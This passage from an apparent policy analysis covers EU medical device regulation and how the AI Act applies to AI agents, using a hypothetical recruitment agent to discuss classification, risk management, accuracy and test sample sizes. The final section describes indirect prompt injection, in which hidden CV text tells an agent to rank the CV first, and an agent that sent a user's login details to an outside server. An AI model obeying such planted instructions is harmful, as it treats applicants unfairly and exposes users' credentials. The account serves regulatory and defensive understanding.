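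Annex ZA also showed that the standard covered little of the directive. Its table listed six essential requirements but marked only one, on side effects, as covered, and that one was subject to four of the deviations. The others were covered in part or not directly, because a standard for managing risk does not prescribe how to design or build a device. SIST's text still said that authorities "strongly recommend" the standard because, in their experience, it led to better compliance.

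Manufacturers and notified bodies objected to the strict reading. Twelve of the 18 members of their working group represented manufacturers or their associations. The working group cited a recital in the directive that required anyone interpreting the duty to reduce risk to take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group also asked where risk reduction should stop if cost never counted, and warned that patients might lose access to affordable devices.

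The group proposed several points at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, such as when the device matched a harmonised standard for that type of product or when further measures would not improve safety. The manufacturer could not trade safety for business advantage. The Commission did not accept the paper. The recital is a good argument against the claim that the law left no room for economic considerations. The group's solution would also have brought cost back indirectly, because the committees that write product standards consider what manufacturers can afford.

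EU legislators settled part of the dispute in the 2017 regulation. Manufacturers must still reduce risks as far as possible, but only "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". If the insulin pump stopped at every unusual reading, it would cause fewer overdoses but leave some users without insulin, so the company would not have to design it that way. The regulation makes no similar exception for cost.

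The international standard also changed in 2019, when a new edition required objective criteria for acceptable risk but still set no acceptable levels, according to SIST (2020). A 2021 European amendment added annexes under which the presumption of conformity applies only if the manufacturer chooses criteria that comply with the regulation. The standard's main text can therefore stay the same worldwide, but a European manufacturer has to read the annexes to know what else the law requires.

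The same gap could open under the AI Act. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It does not mention cost. If the final version of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, let providers reject a safeguard because it was too expensive, the Commission would have to decide whether the standard still covered Article 9. It would be better to settle this during drafting, because the device industry argued about the annexes for years after its own standard was in use.

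### A slow start under the 2017 regulation

The Medical Device Regulation became law in 2017, but no harmonised standard supported it when it began to apply four years later. CEN and CENELEC rejected the Commission's first standardisation request in 2020. The Commission adopted a second one on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the regulation began to apply. The second request covered more than 200 standards, most of them revisions of texts that manufacturers already used.

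*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (European Commission, 2021) cited the first five standards, mostly on sterilisation, on 16 July 2021. EN ISO 13485 followed in January 2022 and EN ISO 14971 in May 2022, a year after the regulation began to apply. The list's numbering reached 51 in April 2026, when the European Commission (2026) added standards for small sterilisers, steam boilers and hearing aids. This is about a quarter of the number requested five years earlier.

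EN 62304 was not on the list in April 2025. The June 2026 update, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026), covers subjects from biological testing to protection against sharp instruments, but not software development. Makers of medical software have therefore worked for years with a standard from 2006, last amended in 2015, that gave them no presumption of conformity under the regulation.

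Manufacturers could use the software standard EN 62304 without a Commission citation under the Medical Device Regulation because the regulation requires them to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". They could argue that EN 62304 represented accepted good practice, and notified bodies that already knew the standard could check the software against it. April 2021 guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, confirmed that manufacturers may use standards the Commission has not cited. They still have to show that the standard is suitable and meets the legal requirement.

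Citation is likely to matter more for AI than it did for medical devices. The device industry coped without citations because it had decades of shared practice and outside assessors who would accept that practice. AI providers have less of both, and most of the standards they need are new. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, assesses its own product, so it may not learn whether an authority accepts its methods until after the sale.

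### Too few notified bodies

The regulation also required every notified body to apply for a new designation under stricter rules. When the Commission proposed longer deadlines in January 2023, it reported that 36 bodies had been redesignated. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications for certificates and issued 1,990. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024 if they continued at the same rate.

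In April 2022, however, 22,793 certificates issued under the old directives were still valid, and 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because some manufacturers planned to withdraw old products, and some certificates cover more devices than others. But the shortfall was large enough to threaten the supply of devices to hospitals.

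In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for devices with old certificates, to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. Manufacturers had contributed to the delay along with notified bodies, because many applied late or sent incomplete files. The number of designated notified bodies has since risen to about 50.

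The AI Act's rules for products will give many of these bodies extra work from August 2028, before the last of the extended deadlines for devices has passed. In July 2026, the European Union allowed bodies that work under product laws, such as device law, to be designated for AI through a single application and a unified assessment. This is meant to speed up designation, but it applies only where the product law itself establishes such a procedure. It could reduce paperwork, but it would not increase the number of assessors who understand machine learning.

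### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system, had not detected the fraud.

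Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel.

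In February 2017 the Court held that the old directive placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice a few months later, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

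PIP had a certified quality system throughout the fraud. An auditor who checks whether a company has a purchasing procedure, and whether its records follow that procedure, can miss that the records are false. Such audits are still useful, since most companies are not run by fraudsters and audits can find honest mistakes. But a quality certificate is weak evidence about a product that the auditor has not tested.

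The Medical Device Regulation partly corrected this weakness. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, they must test a sample of devices or of the production process. For AI systems that need a notified body under the AI Act's own procedure, Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. It also leaves further tests to the notified body's discretion.

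A dishonest AI provider could repeat PIP's trick more easily, by showing the auditor an agent that runs on one model and then giving customers an agent that runs on a cheaper one, without changing any procedures. The auditor could detect this by comparing the provider's bills for model use with the number of tasks its customers ran, or by testing the agent through an ordinary customer account. The first check closely resembles the one Schmitt wanted. Whether devices became safer after the reforms is a statistical question, and one scandal is not enough evidence to settle it.

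### Changing certified software

A manufacturer with a certificate for a high-risk device needs its notified body's approval before making a change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, gives more concrete criteria for software. It applies to devices still on the market under an old certificate, which can stay there during a transition period only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or purpose. After such a change, the device needs a certificate under the new regulation.

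Under the guidance, significant changes include a new diagnostic or treatment feature, a changed algorithm, a major change of operating system and a new way of presenting medical data. Error corrections, security updates and changes that only affect the screen's appearance are not significant. The manufacturer must record its reasons either way, because a notified body or an authority may ask for them.

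Replacing a user's input with an automatic control loop also counts as significant. If the insulin pump used to suggest a dose for the user to confirm, an update that delivered the dose without confirmation would be significant even if the calculation stayed the same. This is a useful precedent for agents because their providers can remove a human approval step by changing one setting.

The guidance is harder to apply to a learned model. If the company retrains its dosing model on new data, the code may stay the same while the doses change. A cautious manufacturer would treat this as a changed algorithm, but it could then need a new assessment for every retraining. The AI Act offers a way to avoid this, because changes that the provider planned in advance and included in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. Providers of agents can also use this rule.

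### Devices that contain high-risk AI

As with AI in a machine, AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component or the device itself, and if the device needs third-party assessment. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which represents member states on AI, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the AI Act and EU medical-device law apply together.

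Software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans meets both conditions. An app that estimates fertile days to help with conception is normally in the lowest device class. Manufacturers assess devices in that class themselves, so the app would not be high-risk even if it used AI. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendment, so its dates for the high-risk rules are out of date.

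The manufacturer of the stroke software can keep one quality management system and one technical file for both laws. The European Union confirmed in the amendment that the AI Act's quality management duties can form part of the system that device law requires.

Risk management is harder to combine. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 defined harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. If the stroke software missed more strokes in women, the delayed treatment would count as harm. But if a device ranked patients for a scarce treatment and unfairly put some last, the discrimination would be a problem under the AI Act even if nobody's health suffered. The Joint Research Centre considers product safety standards a useful reference for AI risk management, but expects the AI standards to cover fundamental rights as well.

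The July 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must identify the duty and the products concerned, and must not reduce the level of protection. It could plausibly find overlap on accuracy, since device manufacturers already have to prove clinical performance. It would find it harder to show that device law matches the AI Act on discrimination.

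### The plan to revise device law

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision of device law. *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The consultant Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

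The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the July 2026 amendment did with machinery, so any AI requirements for the stroke software would have to come from device law. The manufacturer would deal with one law instead of two, but patients' protection would depend on how much of the AI Act the Commission carried over into device law and when.

Parliament's health committee has adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December 2026. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the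 existing rules continue to apply.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed parts of the Council's position but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would create safety gaps. It had criticised the committee's version on similar grounds. Its members earn money from such checks, and one member, TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP. The warning still deserves attention, because PIP deceived its auditors under rules that required fewer checks than today's. The EESC's opinion *Proposal for a Regulation* supports the reform and focuses more on the risk that notified bodies could apply simpler rules in different ways, leaving small manufacturers unsure what they have to prove.

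## When an AI agent is covered

A software company could build two agents on the same language model, with the same code for calling outside tools, and have very different duties for each. If the first agent ranks job applicants, it is a high-risk system and must meet the AI Act's full requirements. If the second summarises meetings, the company normally has to follow only the transparency rules. Smith uses a similar pair in *AI Agents Under EU Law* to show that a company's legal duties for an agent depend on what the agent does.

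Smith's article summarises a longer paper, *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, which rules apply depends on the field an agent works in, the kind of external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. Architecture matters little, because most agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. For example, a customer service agent that processes refunds is normally subject only to the AI Act's transparency rules, but it could become high-risk if a lender used it in credit decisions. The paper therefore advises providers to list everything an agent does, every system it connects to and everyone it affects before they classify it.

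The meeting agent would probably also become high-risk if the company added a feature that scored each employee's contribution to meetings, because Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. If the agent inferred employees' emotions from their voices, it would normally be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

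### The recruitment agent

Suppose the company sells its recruitment agent to a bank. A recruiter at the bank gives the agent a job description and tells it to fill the vacancy. The agent searches professional networking sites for candidates, screens CVs, ranks the applicants and asks the top-ranked ones some initial questions by chat. It then books interviews and drafts rejection emails. It can use the bank's applicant database, its personnel records, the recruiters' calendars and an email account.

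The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A third company supplies the language model and may not know that its model is ranking job applicants. The agent affects everyone who applies, and also people who never applied but whose online profiles it found and passed over. These people probably don't know that the bank considered them.

### Two routes to high risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Union, AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an agent that sends lifts to the floors where people are waiting is not a safety component if a failure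 could only make them wait longer. It is one if a malfunction could make a lift move with its doors open, even though its provider only meant it to save time.

The recruitment agent is high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count, and those under employment include AI intended for recruiting or selecting people.

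An agent's autonomy does not affect its classification under Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. The recruitment agent would therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection. By the same logic, a coding agent that works unsupervised is not high-risk if its purpose is not on the list.

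This makes classification fairly predictable, but it misses harm that comes from an agent's access to other systems. A coding agent that can change a company's live database could delete thousands of customers' records without being classified as high-risk. The AI Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight would not apply to it, though other laws may.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the AI Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

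### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the Annex III list. The provider must show that the system is meant for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
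- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the requirements.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their abilities, reliability or behaviour. A system that ranks applicants by their likely job performance is profiling them.

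The European Commission applies these rules to many recruitment tools in its draft:

| What a separate tool does | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Searches online profiles and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants, even if recruiters can override it | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from skills a recruiter has chosen | Exempt, but high-risk if the tool chooses the skills |
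| Files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews and sends reminders | Exempt |
| Acknowledges applications by email | Exempt |
| Helps a candidate improve their own CV | Not on the Annex III list |

The recruitment agent does both high-risk and exempt tasks. Its provider cannot divide it into modules and claim the exemption for the harmless ones, because the draft treats linked components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. The draft explicitly applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduling tool can keep its exemption only if it is separable and its output is not used to assess applicants.

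Another paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Under a literal reading, an agent that only books interviews could lose its exemption because it coordinates a calendar agent and an email agent, while an ordinary program doing the same job would keep it. The exemption would then depend on the system's architecture. The version with the condition fits the AI Act better, and the Commission should use it in both places.

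### Agents sold for any task

Many agents are not made for one particular use. An office software firm might sell an agent that works with email, files and spreadsheets, and advertise it for "any task". A personnel manager could ask it to rank job applicants as easily as to plan a conference.

The European Commission considers an agent like this high-risk unless its provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. The firm could not rely on a ban on recruitment uses if it also offered customers a ready-made prompt for screening CVs.

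Providers could challenge this interpretation. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose. A provider could argue that a use it never mentioned is at most foreseeable misuse, which does not make a system high-risk. The Commission could reply that "any task" is itself a specification and includes ranking applicants. The Commission has the better argument against a firm that advertises its agent for everything, because otherwise firms could easily avoid the law by describing their agents vaguely. Its argument is weaker against a firm that only describes functions, such as reading files and sending emails.

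A general agent that counted as high-risk would be very hard to bring into compliance, because the provider would have to show that the agent was suitable for hiring, lending, marking exams and every other listed use the provider had not excluded. Most providers will probably exclude these uses. Smith advises sellers of general agent platforms to decide now whether to restrict high-risk uses, through both contract terms and technical controls, or to design for the most serious foreseeable misuse.

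The Commission's general principles call for clear and consistent descriptions of an agent's limits but do not mention technical blocks. A block would still make an exclusion more credible. If the office agent refused to rank job applicants, the firm could show that it intended the exclusion in its terms to be followed. Some users would get around the block, for instance by asking the agent to sort people by experience, but it would protect more applicants than a contract term that few employees read.

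### When the deployer becomes the provider

If the office firm properly excludes recruitment and the bank uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the bank can become the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended rule, under which a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that resold the recruitment agent under its own brand would be an example, although the companies can divide the duties differently by contract.
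- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The bank would be in the last situation, so it would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for an agent it did not build. Article 25 does not require a technical change, so a standing instruction to rank applicants might be enough to change the agent's purpose. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes in ten CVs changes it for the whole bank. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should answer this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists them among several sets of guidelines that the AI Office was still developing in June.

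Once the bank becomes the provider, the office firm no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must normally still help the bank comply, and the 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

But the office firm does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them. This should deter a bank whose lawyers know the rule, but it does little to protect applicants if the personnel department starts using the agent without asking the lawyers.

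The office firm and the bank could also disagree about which of them is the provider. Suppose an authority finds that the firm's exclusion was ineffective because its marketing promoted recruitment. The agent would then have been high-risk from the start, and the bank could argue that it was only ever a deployer. The firm could reply that it had never classified the agent as high-risk, so the bank became the provider by changing the agent's purpose. Article 25 does not specify whose classification counts. The guidelines should settle this too, because otherwise an authority may have to resolve it before it can order anyone to fix the agent.

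### The model underneath

The provider of the recruitment agent is responsible for the whole system, including behaviour that comes from a model it did not train. Under Article 25(4), it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers of tools, services and components, which could help small companies with little bargaining power.

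This rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. This is a practical problem for a company that downloads a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are freely available. The company may have no contact with the developer beyond accepting a standard licence, which is unlikely to promise documentation or help with testing.

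The model supplier has its own duties under the AI Act. The main guidance on them is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The European Commission points to several passages in the code's safety and security chapter that concern a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. These passages apply to providers of models with systemic risk, which is the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm.

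The code therefore covers some of the dangers of agents, but few of those that matter most to a job applicant. A supplier might test whether its model could carry out a cyberattack on its own, but not whether it ranks older applicants lower. The recruitment company would have to test the whole agent for that itself.

The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, even though the code gives no presumption of conformity. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission still publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and model providers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance with their own duties. But the recruitment company cannot use its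 supplier's adherence to the code as proof that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15.

The choice of model can also determine who supervises the agent. If the recruitment company and the model supplier belong to the same corporate group, the AI Office alone supervises the agent, with some exceptions. If they are unrelated, a national authority normally does. Two similar recruitment agents could therefore have different supervisors but face the same requirements. A national authority would supervise the bank in either case, unless the bank belonged to the same group as the provider.

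### Agentic AI in Annex XIV

Notified-body code AIH 0401, in the new Annex XIV, mentions agentic AI. It does not define agents, make them high-risk or require an outside assessment, so it does not affect the recruitment agent, whose provider assesses its own product.

The code matters when a notified body has to assess an agent, such as one that adjusts the settings of a medical device. The body must be designated for both the product, which has a separate set of codes, and the underlying technology. It is unclear whether the manufacturer needs a body with the technology code AIH 0401 or one with AIH 0301, the code for generative AI. On a strict reading, AIH 0401 would cover only the few agents that are not built on a general-purpose model.

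The European Union probably did not intend this, since it would make the reference to agentic AI almost meaningless. Until the Commission clarifies this, a cautious manufacturer should choose a notified body with both codes, if it can find one. It should also ask what experience the body has with agents, because assessors who have only tested a model's answers may not know how to test a long series of actions. The Commission can amend the list through a delegated act, so it could give agents their own code without a new law.

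## Risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity for agents

From 2 December 2027, the provider of the recruitment agent must manage the agent's risks under Article 9 of the AI Act and make it accurate, robust and secure under Article 15. No standard has been cited for either article, so the provider has to work from the Act and from drafts. JTC 21's drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went to public enquiry in May 2026, and its work on accuracy restarted that August.

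### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The provider estimates the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It reduces them in much the same order as a machine designer, starting with safe design and ending with information and training for deployers. It must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The provider must test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if the bank hires apprentices.

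The draft standard is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues still counted more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of it. Germany's comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The final text may therefore differ from the May draft.

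Under the May draft, the provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the agent's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that make it risky. According to Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 version, these characteristics include how autonomous and adaptive the system is. The provider then estimates each risk, tests the agent, adds controls and evaluates the risk that remains. The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider chooses them.

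The draft also has a normative reference to prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so a delay to that text would probably leave the risk management standard incomplete.

### The agent's actions and their risks

An ordinary ranking program produces one output that the provider can examine. The recruitment agent acts on several people in several ways, so a risk analysis organised by action is less likely to miss a risk. The analysis below is inferred from Article 9, not taken from the draft standard.

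| Action | People at risk | What could go wrong | Main measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches online profiles | People who never applied | The agent overlooks people with short profiles or unusual careers | The agent cannot fill a vacancy from searches alone | Medium |
| Screens and ranks CVs | Applicants, especially older or disabled people | The agent ranks one group lower, and the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs | Tests by group, and a sample of low-ranked CVs for the recruiter | High |
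| Asks questions by chat | Applicants writing in a second language | The agent mistakes poor grammar for poor skills | Applicants can ask for a person instead | Medium |
| Books interviews | Applicants and recruiters | The agent books the wrong time | Applicants can change the booking | Low |
| Drafts rejections | Applicants | The recruiter approves fifty drafts without reading them | The agent cannot send emails, and the recruiter must open each draft | Medium |

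Misuse can be deliberate. A recruiter might tell the agent to avoid candidates who are likely to take parental leave. The provider can make the agent refuse that request, but the recruiter could get a similar result by asking for people with uninterrupted careers. The bank might also use the rankings to decide which existing employees to dismiss. CEN-CENELEC's May draft covers both intentional and unintentional misuse, so the provider could not leave these cases out on the grounds that they break its terms of service.

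The provider could reasonably accept the booking risk. It should not accept the ranking risk just because a recruiter makes the final decision, since a recruiter who reads ten of 400 CVs cannot notice a pattern in the other 390. To accept that risk, the provider would need test results showing that the agent treats similarly qualified groups alike.

Acceptable risks can also add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose older applicants get through each of three stages (the profile search, the ranking and the chat) at 90% of the rate of equally qualified younger applicants. Each difference might look tolerable, but older applicants would get through all three stages at only 73% of the younger group's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The May draft has a separate clause on overall residual risk, and the provider should use it to measure the result of the whole process.

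### Why harm to fundamental rights is hard to score

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Both are hard to estimate for the unfair rejection of a job applicant. The applicant learns only that the bank chose someone else, and the bank never finds out how well the applicant would have done the job. The provider can detect discrimination by comparing groups of applicants, but it often lacks the data on ethnicity or disability needed to group them.

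Severity depends on the person affected. Missing one interview matters little to someone with three other offers, but it could be serious for someone who has been out of work for a year. An average score would not show how serious the error is for the second person.

The law also limits how far a provider can treat discrimination as something to keep below a threshold. With narrow exceptions, EU equality law forbids an employer to reject someone because of their ethnic origin, however rarely it happens. But a neutral criterion, such as requiring fluent German, can be lawful even if it disadvantages one group, as long as the employer has a good enough reason for it. A provider therefore needs a lawyer to decide which rule applies before an engineer sets a threshold.

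The May draft deals with these questions in Annex C, which covers differences in how rights are protected and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. The annex is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements.

The provider's analysis may be the only one anyone makes. The Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that this duty does not cover private employers. The bank would therefore not have to make such an assessment before using the agent for hiring.

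### What accuracy means for an agent

Article 15 requires the provider to state the agent's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.

The draft prEN 18229-2 used to cover both accuracy and robustness. On 4 August 2026, JTC 21 began a separate project on accuracy, which will be Part 4 of the series, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN gives the same start date for Part 5, on robustness, and lists no draft of either part. Part 2 keeps its old title in DIN's catalogue, but its abstract now describes a standard on transparency.

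The Commission is unlikely to cite an accuracy standard before December 2027. The drafters can reuse earlier work, but EN 18286 took 29 months to draft. The planned standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a project that supports standards experts. It is therefore unlikely to set an error rate for recruitment. Until a draft appears, providers have to infer from the Act what they must show.

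Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, a policy organisation, argue that accuracy is a poor measure for many agents because it requires a correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The recruitment agent has a correct answer to find when it checks whether a CV mentions a banking licence, but not when it judges who would make the best branch manager.

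The provider can state an error rate for the first kind of task. For rankings, it could measure how often the agent agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters, and whether the order changes when only the names on the CVs change. The bank could use both measures to compare products, though neither proves that the ranking is right, since the recruiters may be biased too.

### How errors compound

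Suppose the agent needs 50 steps to fill a vacancy and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step does not affect the chance of a mistake in another, the probability of getting every step right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The agent would complete only about 60% of vacancies without an error. The result depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
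|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent misreads the job description at the start, it may make dozens of related mistakes in the same run. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, so more than 60% of runs would have none. The agent may also correct some mistakes, and some do no harm. The calculation is therefore a rough guide, but it is a good reason for a provider to state accuracy for the whole task. A bank that read "99% accurate" in the instructions could easily assume that the agent would handle 99 out of 100 vacancies correctly.

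### How many tests are enough

Machinery designers can calculate a failure rate from component data, but the provider of an agent has to estimate one from tests. Suppose it wants to show that the agent makes a serious error, such as mixing up two applicants' files, in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* runs would be 0.999ⁿ. The provider needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

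*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 runs without a failure would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that an agent's failure rate is below one in 1,000. An agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. If one run failed, the provider would need about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim.

A good agent can fail this test by chance. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The provider should therefore set the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance, as Article 9 requires for thresholds. Otherwise it could keep testing until the agent passed.

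A run here means a whole vacancy, from the job description to the shortlist. The provider could simulate vacancies, but creating 3,000 realistic ones with invented applicants would take a lot of work. Testing for discrimination can require even more runs. To support the same failure rate for applicants over 55, the provider would need 3,000 runs that include such applicants. If they appeared in only a tenth of its test vacancies, it would need 30,000 runs in total.

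The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work, that the agent stays the same, and that someone can recognise a failure. Running the same 30 vacancies 100 times would not produce independent runs, because the agent might handle all 30 well and fail on a thirty-first. If the provider tested the agent on junior office jobs in English and the bank then used it to hire traders in Warsaw, the tests would not resemble the work, and the 3,000 successes would be weak evidence of the new failure rate. Deliberately misleading CVs would also make the work differ from the tests, even if the vacancies stayed the same.

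The ISO/IEC draft international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods for exploring a wide range of inputs. Better sampling helps, but it cannot cover kinds of work that nobody thought to include. A careful provider would limit the agent's intended purpose to the languages and types of job tested, and check a sample of real runs after the sale.

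### Robustness over a long run

Article 15 also requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, if the bank's calendar service failed halfway through a booking, a resilient agent would stop and report the problem rather than risk inviting two applicants to the same interview.

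Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act treats robustness too narrowly because it emphasises technical redundancy, such as backup systems, and gives less attention to subtler failures. A backup server would not help if an agent's objective shifted gradually during a long task. The recruitment agent, for instance, could start to favour applicants who reply quickly because they help it fill the vacancy sooner.

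The Act mentions redundancy only as one way to achieve robustness, so its wording also covers a shifting objective. But a provider that tested each step separately would probably miss the shift. The provider should run complete tasks, including slow and interrupted ones, and check whether the agent still applies the recruiter's criteria at the end.

### Instructions hidden in a CV

An applicant could add white text to the white background of a CV, telling the agent to rank the CV first. The recruiter would not see the text, but the agent would read it. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, calls this indirect prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into data that an AI system will later process.

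The attack works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text. Developers train models to follow the instructions and treat the CV as information, but models cannot reliably tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that developers still have work to do on defences. The consequences can be worse than an unfair ranking. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that followed hidden instructions on a webpage and sent its user's login details to an outside server.

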